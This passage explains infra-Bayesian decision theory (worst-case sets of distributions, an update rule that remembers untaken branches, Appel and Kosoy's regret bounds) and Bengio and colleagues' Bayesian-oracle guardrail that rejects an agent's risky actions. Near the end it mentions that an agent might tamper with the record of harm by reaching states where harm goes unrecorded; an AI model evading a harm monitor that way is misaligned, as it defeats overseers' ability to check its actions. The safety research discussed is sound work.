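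Infra-Bayesianism lets a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose a machine prints an endless string of bits. Every second bit is 0, and the rest come from a process far too complicated for the agent to model. An ordinary hypothesis must assign probabilities to all the bits, so every ordinary hypothesis the agent can compute is false. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0. This hypothesis is true, and it is useful because an agent that can choose which bits to bet on can bet on every second one and always win.

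Formally, a hypothesis of this basic kind is a closed, convex set of distributions, convex meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The agent values a policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks that distribution "Murphy". The agent does better than its guarantee if nothing is actually working against it.

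*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities can describe fairly well how a cup moves when the robot pushes it, but not what the people in the house will do, especially as they react to the robot. The robot can use one probability distribution for the cup and a set of distributions for the people. Brittany Gelb's introduction, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, describes a related use, in which an agent groups detailed states into coarse ones, stays agnostic about the details, and still has a guarantee for the full world.

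### Remembering the branches not taken

Infra-Bayesianism also deals with reversed plans, but by changing the update rule instead of restricting the set. Diffractor and Vanessa's example has a fair coin. The agent sees how it lands, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in:

| | Coin shows tails | Coin shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" | 1 for "heads", 0 for "tails" |
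| Reverse heads | 0.5 for either | 1 for "tails", 0 for "heads" |

When the coin shows tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in the first environment and does no harm in the second. If it also says "tails" when the coin shows heads, it averages 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so it is guaranteed an average of at least 0.5. If it says "heads" instead, it averages 1 in the first and 0.25 in the second, which guarantees only 0.25, so the best plan is to say "tails" whatever the coin shows.

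Now the coin lands heads. An agent that looks only at what can still happen sees that either answer could earn 0, so its plan no longer looks better than the alternative. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps two things for each environment $i$: the probability it gave to what happened, $p_i$, and the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, $b_i$. It then picks the answer $a$ with the highest

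$$\min_i\big\{p_i\,\mathbb{E}_i[r\mid a]+b_i\big\}$$

Heads has a probability of 0.5 in both environments. The tails branch contributes 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" therefore guarantees 0.25, and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5.

The rule also works for the urn. When the agent learns that the ball isn't green, it still counts what green would have paid, so it still values blue at $60 and red at $45 and keeps its bet.

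Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to any rule that makes an agent stick to its best plan. Such an agent will bet on blue if green would have paid $90, and on red if green would have paid nothing, even though it knows the ball isn't green. They ask of an earlier proposal with this feature, "Why let a state irrelevant to your present situation affect your decision?" The infra-Bayesian answer is that an agent that ignores that state ends up breaking plans it had good reason to make. Most people would want an agent both to act only on what is still possible and to carry out its best plan. A Bayesian with a single prior does both, but a pessimist with a set of priors often has to give up one. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps to its plan, so it also has to know what it would have done and earned in branches that never happened.

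### Regret against a guarantee

Appel and Kosoy study how quickly an agent can learn which sets are right. The agent starts with a class of models. Each model $M$ assigns a set of outcome distributions to every action, and nature may choose from that set however it likes, even in response to what the agent has done. If $M$ is true, the agent's regret over $T$ rounds is

$$T\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]$$

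in the worst environment that $M$ allows. The first term is what the agent could guarantee if it knew $M$, and the second is what it earns. Several models can be true at once. A model that allows anything is always true and usually guarantees very little, but an agent with low regret against every true model does about as well as the most favorable of their guarantees. This partly answers the charge that the set is arbitrary, because the agent learns it from data, though a designer still has to supply the class.

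This benchmark replaces the best action in hindsight, the usual benchmark in adversarial problems, because an earlier theorem shows that regret against the usual one can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

Their algorithm alternates between estimating and deciding. An estimator designed like a prediction market produces a current model. The agent then chooses its action probabilities so that, if any other model in the class is true, the agent either loses little or gets data that count against the current estimate. Vague models are hard to refute because almost any outcome fits them.

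For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret is at most about

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The previous bound was $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$. With 10 states, four actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, the average loss per episode falls from about 3.4 to 0.6, out of a possible 10 if each step pays at most 1. The improvement takes longer to appear in larger worlds. With 100 states, the new bound becomes the better one only after about 400 million episodes. For a simpler problem, robust linear bandits, Appel and Kosoy also get regret that grows with $\sqrt T$, and reduce its dependence on the dimension of the model class from $Z^2$ to $Z$.

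These results show what an agent can learn, but the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows with $\sqrt T$ under these conditions is an open question. The theory also assumes that the agent knows its reward function. Because the environment resets after each episode, a disaster can lose the agent at most one episode's reward, whereas the disasters that worry safety researchers would not be limited in this way.

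### Rejecting actions that might do harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst case only to estimate the probability of harm. One system proposes an action. A separate predictor, the oracle, gives an upper bound on the probability that the action violates a safety requirement, and a guardrail rejects the action if that bound is too high. The proposing system's reward estimates can be arbitrarily optimistic.

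They compare the oracle to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions could outvote the one who correctly foresees harm. Listening to the most worried member is safe, but gives a far-fetched theory as much influence as a likely one. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the highest product of credibility and predicted harm:

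$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

where $D$ is the data and $x$ is the situation and proposed action. For example:

| | Credibility | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 70% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Theory 2 | 29% | 10% | 2.9% |
| Theory 3 | 1% | 100% | 1.0% |

The average prediction is 4.6% and the most worried theory's is 100%. The rule picks theory 2, so its limit is 10%.

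With enough data, the true chance of harm is provably no higher than the chance predicted by $\tilde\tau$, the theory with the highest product of credibility and predicted chance of harm. This holds because the true theory $\tau^*$ eventually becomes the most credible one. Since $\tilde\tau$ is then no more credible than $\tau^*$ but its product is at least as high, it must predict at least as high a chance of harm.

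The proof assumes that observations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that the true theory is on a countable list and has a prior above zero. It doesn't establish how much data is required, which depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. If the true theory gains an average of 0.01 nats on a rival with each observation, its odds against that rival take about 460 observations to rise by a factor of 100. If theory 3 is true but there is still too little data to identify it, the limit of 10% is badly wrong, and the calculation doesn't reveal the error.

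An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues treat this case as well. One way to get a limit here is to reuse the inequality behind the precedent theorem. If the true theory has prior probability $w$, its credibility stays at or above $\delta w$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and then at every step,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau:\,P(\tau\mid D)\ge\delta w}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

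With $w$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, any theory with a credibility of at least one in 10,000 can block an action, so Theory 3 blocks the action in the table. As many as 10,000 theories could meet this threshold at once. With that many, one may well predict harm from almost any action, which is Harsanyi's problem again.

Developers wouldn't have to define harm for this, but they would need data about it, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of that data to future work. They also warn that an agent might tamper with the record of harm by reaching unusual states in which harm occurs but isn't recorded. Suppose the record is accurate in those states according to one theory and wrong according to another, but both theories predict the same observations. The first result doesn't cover this case, because it requires every theory to make different predictions about the data. The second still holds,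 because it doesn't need evidence to distinguish the theories, but only if the theory in which the record is wrong was on the list from the start.
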